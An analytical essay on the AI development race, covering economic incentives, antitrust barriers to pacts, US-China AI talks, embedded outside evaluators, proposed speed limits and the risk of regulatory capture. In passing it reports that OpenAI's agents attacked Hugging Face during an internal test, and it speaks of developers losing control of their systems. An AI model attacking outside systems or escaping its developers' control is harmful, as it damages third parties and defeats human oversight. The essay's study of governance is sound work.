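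The Soviet government matched the United States in missiles but let it pull far ahead in civilian computing. From the early 1960s, the Soviet computer scientist Viktor Glushkov promoted a national network to manage the planned economy. The historian Benjamin Peters recounts in "How Not to Network a Nation" (2016) how ministries fought over control of it until the leadership declined to fund the full plan in 1970. The Soviet Union also decided to copy IBM's computers instead of trying to outdo them. In China, by contrast, four scientists warned Deng Xiaoping in 1986 that foreign research programmes would leave the country behind. He approved their proposal within days, and the resulting 863 Program paid for research on computing, including intelligent machines.

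A state without private capital would probably race to build AI if it saw AI as a weapon or a test of national strength, but it might be slow to build chatbots and office software. The AI race began largely among companies selling such products, so a socialist world might well have had a later race, led by the military from the start.

### Why it is so fast

Capitalism better explains the speed of the AI race. Someone who expects an enormous return from AI can raise money from investors who agree, without convincing a planning ministry. An official who approves a risky project gains little if it succeeds and may lose his job if it fails. Governments also have to worry about unemployment and unrest, while a company that replaces workers can leave those problems to others.

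Private investment in AI is large even by the standards of great state projects. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of American GDP in their most expensive years. Timcke cites $285.9 billion in private American investment in AI in 2025, roughly 0.9% of GDP. Only part of that went to frontier developers, but no government has shown any sign of spending so much on AI in peacetime.

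He also reports that American private investment was more than 23 times China's, which would put China's at about $12 billion. That comparison leaves out public money. If all of the Bank of China's planned 1 trillion yuan were included and spread over five years, China's total would be around $40 billion a year, and American private investment would still be seven times as large. Chip restrictions and the size of the American economy explain some of the gap, but a country with such deep private capital markets can clearly finance a faster race.

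Shared ownership can also slow a race down. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team is more careful when it minds a rival's success less. Google owns all of DeepMind and part of Anthropic, so it would profit if either won. But this helps only if owners can influence the people who run the companies, and so far those people don't appear to be racing any less.

### Who gets the gains

Some companies profit from the race whoever wins it. A firm that sells chips, electricity or buildings to every AI developer would lose some revenue if they all slowed down, so it has a reason to oppose an agreement to slow down even if every developer wants one. Some of the lobbying that invoked China came from such firms.

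Who gains from finished AI depends heavily on how many companies can supply it. Suppose an AI that costs $8,000 a year to run can do a job that now costs an employer $80,000. If many developers sell equally good systems, competition pushes the price towards $8,000, and the $72,000 saving goes to employers and, if they compete too, to their customers. If only one developer has such a system, it can charge $70,000 and keep $62,000. The worker loses the job either way. An agreement among developers that made AI safer could therefore also make it more expensive if the agreement kept newcomers out.

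Promises to share profits have not been reliable. OpenAI originally limited its first investors to 100 times their money, with anything above that going to its nonprofit. Lovely said in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a This Is Hell! interview about his article, that no mechanism ensured OpenAI would share the money with the world, so people had to take its word. OpenAI dropped the limit when it restructured in October 2025 and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company's shares instead.

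How people divide the gains can affect whether there is a race. In the philosophy teacher's model, if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a side that trusts its rival would still race if the risk were below 10%. A tax that took half of the winner's gains would lower that threshold to about 5%. But a government that collected half the profits, or owned half the shares, would have a new reason to want its own companies to win.

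## Why have governments and international bodies not supplied the coordination?

Governments often restrain private companies. They keep new drugs off the market until the makers have tested them, and they can ground every aircraft of the same type after a crash. No government has yet made its AI developers slow down. Calling this a coordination failure assumes that some institution could have done it. We can test that assumption by asking how hard the obstacles are to overcome and whether people facing similar ones have ever reached an agreement.

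### Private power and cautious states

In *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, published by Just Security, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman describes three obstacles. Private companies now lead research that universities used to do, most states fear that strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere, and global bodies deal badly with collective action problems such as climate change.

Universities released most machine learning models in 2014, but by 2022 companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. Regulators have far fewer resources than these companies. Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, reports that in 2023 the UK committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute, which is less than major AI companies spend in a week.

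Private development explains why governments know less about AI than the companies do, but not why governments accept this. Airlines and drug makers are also private, and they hand over their test results because the law requires it. Chatham House says governments lack the legal authority to make AI developers disclose what they know. A legislature could grant that authority if it wanted to.

Regulators who fear losing investment face a collective action problem of their own. A small country with strict rules may lose business without making AI built elsewhere any safer, so Chesterman thinks it is rational for small countries to hold back from regulating. The argument is weaker for the United States, because few other countries could offer its developers the same chips, electricity, staff and investors. Both the United States and China also appear able to restrain companies when they want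 to. The United States has acted on AI when the target was foreign, by restricting China's access to chips. China broke up technology companies between 2020 and 2023, at a cost of trillions of dollars in share value.

Governments and international bodies may still not know when to act. Chesterman cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to control while it is new, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, control is slow and expensive.

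The United Nations usually works by consensus, which lets the least willing members water down an agreement. But the United States and China could make a deal without the UN. According to Chatham House, they are deadlocked because the United States sees no point in accepting limits by treaty when it could regulate its companies at home if it chose to, and China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to its training methods and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Only China's reason is about verification, while the American one sounds more like an unwillingness to accept limits.

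### Would a pact be legal?

Competition law gives companies a reason, or an excuse, not to make a pact of their own. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to produce less is a classic violation because it raises prices. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that a court could view a joint slowdown the same way.

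Carmakers have faced legal trouble over agreements of this kind. In 2019, the US Justice Department investigated four that had agreed with California to cut emissions by more than federal rules required, but it dropped the case within months. In 2021, the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean exhaust fumes better than the law demanded. That case shows why competition law exists, since rivals who agree to hold back a technology can harm the public.

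Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of a lawsuit may deter companies from cooperating, even if they would win. The forms of cooperation he lists range from telling one another about accidents to pausing together when a model crosses a danger threshold. In 2014, American regulators announced that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that this doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies therefore have the least legal certainty about slowing down together.

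General guidance might have helped, but the US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that they collected comments on a replacement until May 2026 without issuing one. An older law on joint research gives registered projects protection that Holland & Knight considers only partial.

The companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption to coordinate on safety. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Altman said companies should start work on safety without waiting for an exemption or a law (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*). His policy chief, Chris Lehane, is quoted as seeing no need for a waiver for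 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to coordinate on safety (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). But in October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Both positions could be right, because companies can probably discuss safety under existing law but may need protection before they promise one another to slow down.

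Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. He thinks they want to keep out new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. The suspicion is reasonable, since a pact that made AI safer could also increase its members' profits.

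A developer that wanted a pact could easily ask US antitrust officials about it first. The Justice Department has a procedure for reviewing a company's plans in advance, and the head of its antitrust division has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. But an American waiver wouldn't apply in Europe, where the companies have "nobody to ask", according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

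Competition law can help explain why rival developers haven't agreed among themselves to slow down, but not why governments haven't required them to, since a law ordering every developer to go slower wouldn't be an agreement among competitors. Governments can also allow competitors to coordinate, as the American government did during the Covid-19 pandemic when it protected medical suppliers that worked together from antitrust suits.

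### Waiting for a disaster

Chatham House argues that binding rules for AI may become politically possible only after a crisis. Experts had long understood the risks of nuclear power and of weakly regulated banks, but governments agreed on much stronger rules only after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 and the financial crash in 2008. A crisis forces quick decisions and makes it harder for opponents to block them.

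After Chernobyl, governments found it much easier to promise to report nuclear accidents than to change how they ran reactors. Within five months, they had adopted a treaty that required countries to warn one another about accidents. A treaty on the safety of power stations took another eight years, and it relied on countries reviewing one another's reports.

Something similar may have begun in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. By the end of September, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither had agreed to build AI more slowly.

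Even a crisis doesn't guarantee coordination. Covid-19 killed millions of people, but countries took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic treaty, and the United States had left the talks by then. Chatham House accepts that crises have not reliably produced good governance, and recommends preparing rules and institutions beforehand. Its argument also has a frightening implication for AI, because if only a disaster can produce an agreement, the disaster must be large enough to alarm governments but small enough to survive, and nobody can control its size.

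### When restraint worked

Some agreements came before the worst had happened. The table compares four well-known cases with a slowdown in frontier AI.

| Case | Parties | Cost of restraint | Means of checking | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on ozone, 1987 | 24 countries and the European Community at first, now 198 parties | Low compared with the benefit | Reports on production and trade, air samples | Other chemicals |
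| Partial nuclear test ban, 1963 | 3 at first, later more than 100 | Low | Fallout, seismometers, satellites | Underground tests |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | About 190 | High for states with dangerous enemies, low for most others | International inspectors | Protection by allies, help with nuclear power |
| Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, 1975 | About 150 people, mostly scientists | Months of delay, little money | Colleagues and research funders | Safer experiments |
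| Slower frontier AI | A few companies and two leading states | Possibly a company's market or a state's military lead | Large data centres are visible, software is not | Weaker or more specialised AI |

The Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. American government estimates from the 1980s put the treaty's benefits to the United States at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer, and its cost at $21 billion. Even if no other country had joined, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. Cutting CFCs was therefore the best choice for the United States whatever other countries did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. The AI equivalent would be one of Katja Grace's cases where racing is a mistake even against a rival who races.

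Poorer countries had less reason to join the Montreal Protocol, so the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, and richer members later set up a fund to cover poorer members' costs. Cheating also leaves evidence in the air, which breaking an AI agreement would not. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions later fell.

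In the test ban talks, the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check for underground explosions. The Soviet Union offered no more than three. They settled by banning only tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. This greatly reduced fallout, but both countries went on to carry out more tests than before. An AI agreement that covered only giant data centres might similarly shift competition to better software, which would be harder to detect.

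A later treaty, from 1996, bans all nuclear tests but has never entered into force, because some of the countries that must ratify it have not. Even so, North Korea is the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon in the first quarter of this century. An agreement can influence states without legally binding them, at least when they give up little by complying. The main nuclear powers already had data from hundreds of tests and could use computer simulations instead of testing again.

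The Non-Proliferation Treaty required a larger sacrifice and was openly unequal. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and barred the other members from acquiring any. Most of those others had no urgent need for a bomb, or had an ally with one. India, Pakistan and Israel, which all had dangerous enemies, never joined. Iraq joined and then ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. This is a discouraging precedent for the kind of AI agreement that Amodei wants, which would preserve an American lead.

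In the Asilomar case, biologists coordinated without a disaster or a treaty. They had learned to combine genes from different species, and some worried that they might create a dangerous microbe. In 1974, a group of them publicly asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, everybody did. At Asilomar in California the following February, scientists replaced the pause with safety precautions that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the American research, turned these into rules for its grant holders in 1976.

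The biologists were few, knew one another and had little money at stake. AI researchers tried something similar at the same place in 2017 and agreed on 23 principles, one of which was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind were among the endorsers. But the principles had no funder behind them who could withhold money from anyone who ignored them, and investors were soon paying developers to go faster.

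AI compares well with these cases only in the number of parties, so it is hard to believe that any institution could have persuaded the United States and China to give up superintelligence. A narrower agreement, such as one on sharing warnings or meeting minimum standards for testing, would have required them to sacrifice much less.

### A score for tragedy

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, tries to put a number on how hard coordination is. His "Tragedy Index" rates a problem on five conditions:

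- how many parties there are
- how much each one's choice harms the others
- how strongly each is tempted to defect
- how much they all lose by failing to cooperate
- how hard it is to enforce an agreement

Each condition scores 10 if it is low, 100 if medium, 1,000 if high and 10,000 if extreme. The index is the geometric mean of the five scores (the fifth root of their product). Transformative AI scores high on two conditions and extreme on three, for an index of 3,981. Climate change, bank runs and rivalry between nuclear powers each have an index of 1,000.

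Dasdan describes the difference as "orders-of-magnitude", but AI's score of 3,981 is only about four times nuclear rivalry's 1,000. Even that ratio depends on his scale, in which each step up multiplies a score by 10. If each step multiplied it by 2, AI would score only 1.5 times as high as nuclear rivalry. He admits that the choice of 10 is somewhat arbitrary.

The ratings are his own judgments, and a few changes to them would eliminate the gap. He rates the number of parties as high for AI and low for nuclear rivalry, although the frontier AI race has few serious competitors. If he rated the number of parties as low for AI too, its index would fall to 1,585. If he also rated enforcement as high instead of extreme, on the grounds that inspectors can find large data centres, AI would score exactly 1,000. He also puts today's AI competition at about 1,000, but his ratings for it give 1,585.

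A more serious problem is that a high score doesn't seem to rule out successful coordination. Governments insured deposits, which largely ended bank runs by ordinary depositors, and nuclear rivals have signed several treaties. Bank runs also fail one of Dasdan's conditions, that defecting must be the best choice whatever others do. A depositor who expects everyone else to leave their money in the bank has no reason to withdraw, so a bank run is closer to a stag hunt.

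The index is still a reasonable checklist. Dasdan's most useful point is that the problem requires all five conditions, so removing one can solve it, as deposit insurance did for bank runs. The numbers add nothing to this point and are not good evidence that AI is four times as hard to govern as nuclear weapons.

### The rules in December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more, and to restrict a model or remove it from the market. These powers cover American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe.

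The EU AI Act lets a developer train its next model as quickly as it likes, provided it manages the risks well enough to satisfy the Commission. A developer can also keep a model out of Europe. Chatham House reports that the EU has moved away from safety and towards competitiveness because of pressure from industry and fear of an American backlash. The "Brussels effect", in which other countries copy European rules, has not yet appeared in AI.

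American states have passed lighter laws. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish their safety plans, report critical incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for such a company. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI.

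California nearly passed a stronger law in August 2024, when its legislature approved SB 1047, a bill on safety tests for powerful models. The bill would have covered companies that did business in California wherever they were based, so it would have bound most of the leading Western developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it might give the public a false sense of security. The bill is some of the best evidence that institutions could have acted, since it needed only the governor's signature to become law. It would have made it harder for developers to gain an advantage by skipping tests, though it wouldn't have slowed AI down directly.

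The federal government has relied on companies' promises. In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that Trump has dismissed the safety concerns as a "hoax" and criticised the idea of guardrails. As long as he holds that view, his preferences explain the lack of federal rules better than any inability to cooperate.

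### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump nevertheless agreed with Xi Jinping at their Washington summit in September to hold a dialogue on AI risks, with the first exchange due by November, and to set up the channel for incidents. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested that the talks might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On 10 November he added that the two sides would share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

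Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted China's ability to rent advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China threatened to retaliate. Trump and Xi had a friendly meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

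Bessent reported the most specific result the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". This goes further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Compliance would be very hard to verify, because from outside, an officer who considers a machine's advice carefully looks much like one who approves everything it recommends. The new agreement also does nothing to slow the race, and Bessent said in the same interview that American developers had to keep their lead.

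Even the incident channel needs more work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept the current ranking.

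### Failure or slow success?

Earlier agreements also took a long time. Scientists first warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer in 1974, thirteen years before the Montreal Protocol. The campaign against nuclear tests grew after an American hydrogen bomb contaminated a Japanese fishing boat in 1954, nine years before the partial test ban. Ireland first proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, ten years before one was agreed. The exception was the biologists, whose first public worries were followed by official rules in about three years.

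Governments have not been slow to respond to AI compared with their responses to ozone depletion or nuclear testing. In May 2023, the leaders of the main AI companies publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. By December 2026, about three and a half years later, Europe had binding rules on AI, two large American states had laws, and the US and Chinese governments had begun to talk.

Negotiating a treaty may take too long for AI. If the chance of a catastrophe were 2% a year, an invented figure, the total risk would be about 6% over a three-year wait for an agreement and about 23% over a thirteen-year wait. A late treaty could still repair most of the damage to the ozone layer because the layer deteriorated gradually, but an AI agreement would be useless if it came after someone had lost control of a superintelligence.

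Progress has also been unsteady. The United States and China both signed a declaration on AI risks at a British summit in November 2023, but the United States refused to sign the one issued at a similar summit in Paris in February 2025. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but these did not become a regular dialogue.

The incident channel could turn out differently if the two governments do the work that Triolo describes. An American law requiring companies to report serious incidents would be useful even if China never sent a warning, because the government would learn how often developers lose control of their systems. The two leaders will have another chance to advance the channel when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

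## What should be done, and by whom?

A channel for reporting AI incidents would be useful whatever is driving the AI race, but the usefulness of most other remedies depends on the cause. For example, an agreement to slow down achieves little with a government that would rather race. Nor does public ownership help much if officials would race as hard as shareholders.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | Who must act | Signs that the remedy is misdirected |
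|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination failure | Binding limits, with verification | Congress for American developers, the US and Chinese governments together | Developers lobby against limits that would bind their rivals too |
| The competitors prefer to race | Evidence of danger, liability, laws that bind the unwilling | Researchers, courts, legislatures | Developers slow down as soon as they know their rivals will |
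| The technology would arrive anyway | Protective technology first, and preparation for its arrival | Research funders, safety researchers, governments | An agreement holds back a valuable technology for decades |
| The economic and political order | Public ownership, taxes on profits, legal duties to the public | Voters and legislatures | Publicly owned developers are just as reckless |

These remedies overlap, because a law limiting how fast American developers could go would let developers who want to slow down do so and would restrain those who don't. Congress wouldn't need to know which companies sincerely want to slow down. Amodei argues for regulation because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

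Some preparations are worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be smaller than developers say. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, call these "low-regret" actions. Their think tank, the Institute for Progress (IFP), wants the US government to use its dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. The government will have wasted some research money if nobody ever signs one, but without that research the two countries may have to wait years for a way to verify an agreement they suddenly both want.

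### Letting outsiders in

Amodei proposed three steps in September. Every frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company, developers in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to take the first step alone.

Anthropic has given six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, company laptops, office space and nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic may ask it to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

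OpenAI promised to match this, and signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but says it falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged.

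This kind of openness can spread without a law. If evaluators find little wrong at one company, customers and recruits will wonder what the others are hiding. The next most careful company then has a reason to let evaluators in, which makes the remaining ones look worse. But this works only if people believe the evaluators and care about what they find.

The companies have given some reasons for doubt. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators publish, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed three days later. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. Its first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI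 and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody doing this work should have other significant business with the company they evaluate.

Even a fully independent evaluator can't stop a release. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that testers of OpenAI's Astra model told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, but bank supervisors work for authorities that can punish a bank. Even that power isn't always enough, since Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed in 2023. It is useful for a developer to let evaluators in whatever its rivals do, but someone outside the company has to be able to act on what they find.

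### A speed limit

The second step requires other companies to follow. In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress to pass a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and limit the pace of development. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* (2026) reports that the plan would let public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

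This waiting period would matter little today but a great deal if AI took over most of the work of building AI. The table shows how many generations of AI a developer could complete in a year if each generation had to help build the next.

| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 days | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

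Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own as an experiment. A developer that adopted a longer wait alone would be at a disadvantage, because a rival with no wait could get through ten times as many generations in the second row. Developers could also weaken the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counted as "much more capable", so somebody has to define and measure capability.

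OpenAI suggests measuring the frontier partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among ten possible next words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. Publishing a good measure might also make the race more dangerous, since the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model is greatest when everyone knows who is ahead.

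OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits among themselves, but it doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. The fish farmers' voluntary pact had the same defect. But OpenAI has described the problem well. It says it paused its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

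Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports an easier proposal from Elon Musk, who said that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This would prevent some misuse, but it wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test.

### What to ask of China

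For the third step, Amodei describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a complete pause, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* explains. The first level would give Americans some protection even if China ignored it, because American models would refuse to help a terrorist make a plague. The terrorist could still turn to a Chinese model, however.

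A limit on how fast AI improves itself, which is near the top of the scale, would need the agreement of both the United States and China. Amodei cites as a precedent SALT, the American-Soviet arms talks that produced limits on missile launchers in 1972. Satellites could count launchers, but a data centre where AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, if China would accept them and the United States would accept the equivalent at home. Until then, any such agreement would have to rely on what is easier to see, such as the number and size of data centres.

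The New Indian Express also draws on a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader in a race may pause while the country behind it sprints to catch up. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see catastrophe as worse than it had thought, and a shortage of chips doesn't stop it. Amodei's essay spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. If the model is right, he has his priorities backwards. But chip restrictions could still delay China while its leaders reconsidered the danger, and the model can't be used to predict how they would react to a frightening report from an American company.

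### Making an agreement easier to keep

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) names five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety. One is high trust, meaning that each expects the other to cooperate. The other four concern the payoffs, and a stag hunt with invented numbers illustrates them. Two careful developers get 10 each, and two careless ones get 4 each. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the careless one gets 8. With these payoffs, a developer can expect to do better by being careful only if it is at least 67% sure that the other will be careful too.

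| Condition | Change to the payoffs | Possible means | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67% |
| Shared upside | Both careful: 12 instead of 10 | Sharing profits or research | 50% |
| Low exposure | Careful against careless: 2 instead of 0 | Guaranteed computing power for a developer that falls behind | 50% |
| Low advantage | Careless against careful: 6 instead of 8 | Taking untested models off the market | 50% |
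| Shared downside | Both careless: 2 instead of 4 | Liability for both | 50% |

If all four payoffs change, being careful is at least as good for a developer as being careless, whatever the other developer does, so the two don't need to trust each other. Governments could therefore make a slowdown easier to sustain even if they can't detect every violation. Of the four changes, limiting what a developer loses by finishing second gets the least attention in public debate. A developer that expects to go bankrupt if it finishes second will take enormous risks to finish first, so protecting the loser from bankruptcy might do as much good as inspections.

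Some of these changes might need only better information. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield think developers and states may wrongly believe that they can safely ignore the risks or that their interests conflict more than they do. They recommend correcting these beliefs and making sure each side knows that the other understands the benefits of cooperating. This would help if the race is a stag hunt that looks like a prisoner's dilemma. In a deadlock, it would only confirm that the competitors don't want an agreement.

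### Public money and public owners

People who blame the economic order tend to favour public AI, which can mean two different policies. One is for a government to pay for its own model and let anyone use it, as Switzerland did with Apertus. This would give hospitals and universities an alternative to private companies and let independent scientists study a model without a company's permission, but private developers would keep racing.

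The other policy is public ownership of the frontier developers, which in principle deals directly with the externality. Shareholders who don't pay for most of a $10 trillion disaster may accept a 5% chance of one for an average gain of about $22 billion, but an owner who bore all the damage would not.

A national government wouldn't bear all of the damage either. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so if the damage fell evenly on everyone, Americans would suffer about $400 billion of it. That would reduce the average gain by $20 billion and still leave a government owner slightly ahead. A government that counted only its own citizens' losses could therefore still choose the early release.

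Governments have also found it hard to own or promote a dangerous technology while regulating it. The US Atomic Energy Commission was supposed to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe, and Congress split it up in 1974 after years of complaints that it was too lenient. If the US government owned OpenAI and Anthropic, it could end the race between them by merging them, but it would have more reason to want its own company to beat China's.

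An owner that represented the whole world would avoid this problem. In 1946, the United States proposed something close to this in the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous nuclear plant. The Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union could not have vetoed punishments. The Soviet Union refused and went on building its own bomb. Public ownership on that scale requires rivals to agree, which they have not done in the AI race.

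### Cartels and captured regulators

An agreement that restrains the leading developers can also protect them from competition. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) points out that Anthropic voluntarily accepted embedded evaluators and then asked governments to impose them on its competitors, which is a familiar way to raise rivals' costs. The article compares this to what the economist Bruce Yandle called "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they profited when legal shops were closed. In Il Foglio's view, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has both the moral motive and the commercial one.

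Il Foglio cites the $5.3 billion in reported federal lobbying spending in 2025 as evidence that companies usually want regulation. This is weak evidence, because companies also lobby to block rules and to win contracts. Amodei could support regulation both out of conviction and because it would benefit his company, and still be right about the danger.

Anthropic's proposed framework would apply only to a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and either has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. This is Anthropic's answer to the charge that it wants to burden newcomers, since a start-up would be exempt until it was quite large. The rules would still weigh more on a company just above the threshold. If compliance cost $20 million a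 year, that would be 4% of $500 million in revenue but only 0.04% of $50 billion. The exemption could also let a small, careless developer build something dangerous, particularly since Anthropic expects the computing power needed for dangerous models to fall.

The American Conservative raises a different conflict of interest. METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, who is Dario Amodei's sister. METR doesn't take money from AI companies, and its reports have embarrassed them, but readers should know about the connection. The article is less convincing when it says Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. Tom's Guide describes the $1 billion as the minimum that each of the two companies expects to invest in AI safety over that period.

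Rules that start out strict can weaken later. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation and design it for their own benefit. Amodei's model for AI regulation is the Federal Aviation Administration, which had let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two 737 MAX planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people, before regulators grounded the model. AI regulators would be even more tempted to rely on the companies' staff because few other people understand the systems. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy California's law and keeps another that it treats as the real one.

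A safety agreement would differ from an ordinary cartel by leaving prices alone, letting newcomers join on the same terms, and expiring unless a legislature renewed it. The evaluators would need funding that the companies don't control, such as a compulsory fee paid to a public body that chooses the evaluators.

### The danger of an enforcer

The more frightening danger is that anyone strong enough to stop the race could also rule. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that would let the authorities intervene before anyone could use a weapon of mass destruction. He discusses it as a possible response to weapons that anyone could make at home, and recognizes that a tyrant could use it.

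Controlling an AI race among a few developers doesn't require anything like this. As long as the most capable models need huge data centres, inspectors can monitor buildings and chips rather than people. The longer governments wait, the more this may change. If a few people with ordinary computers could build a superintelligence, restraining them would take far more surveillance than restraining a handful of companies does now. Someone who fears a police state therefore has a reason to support modest controls early.

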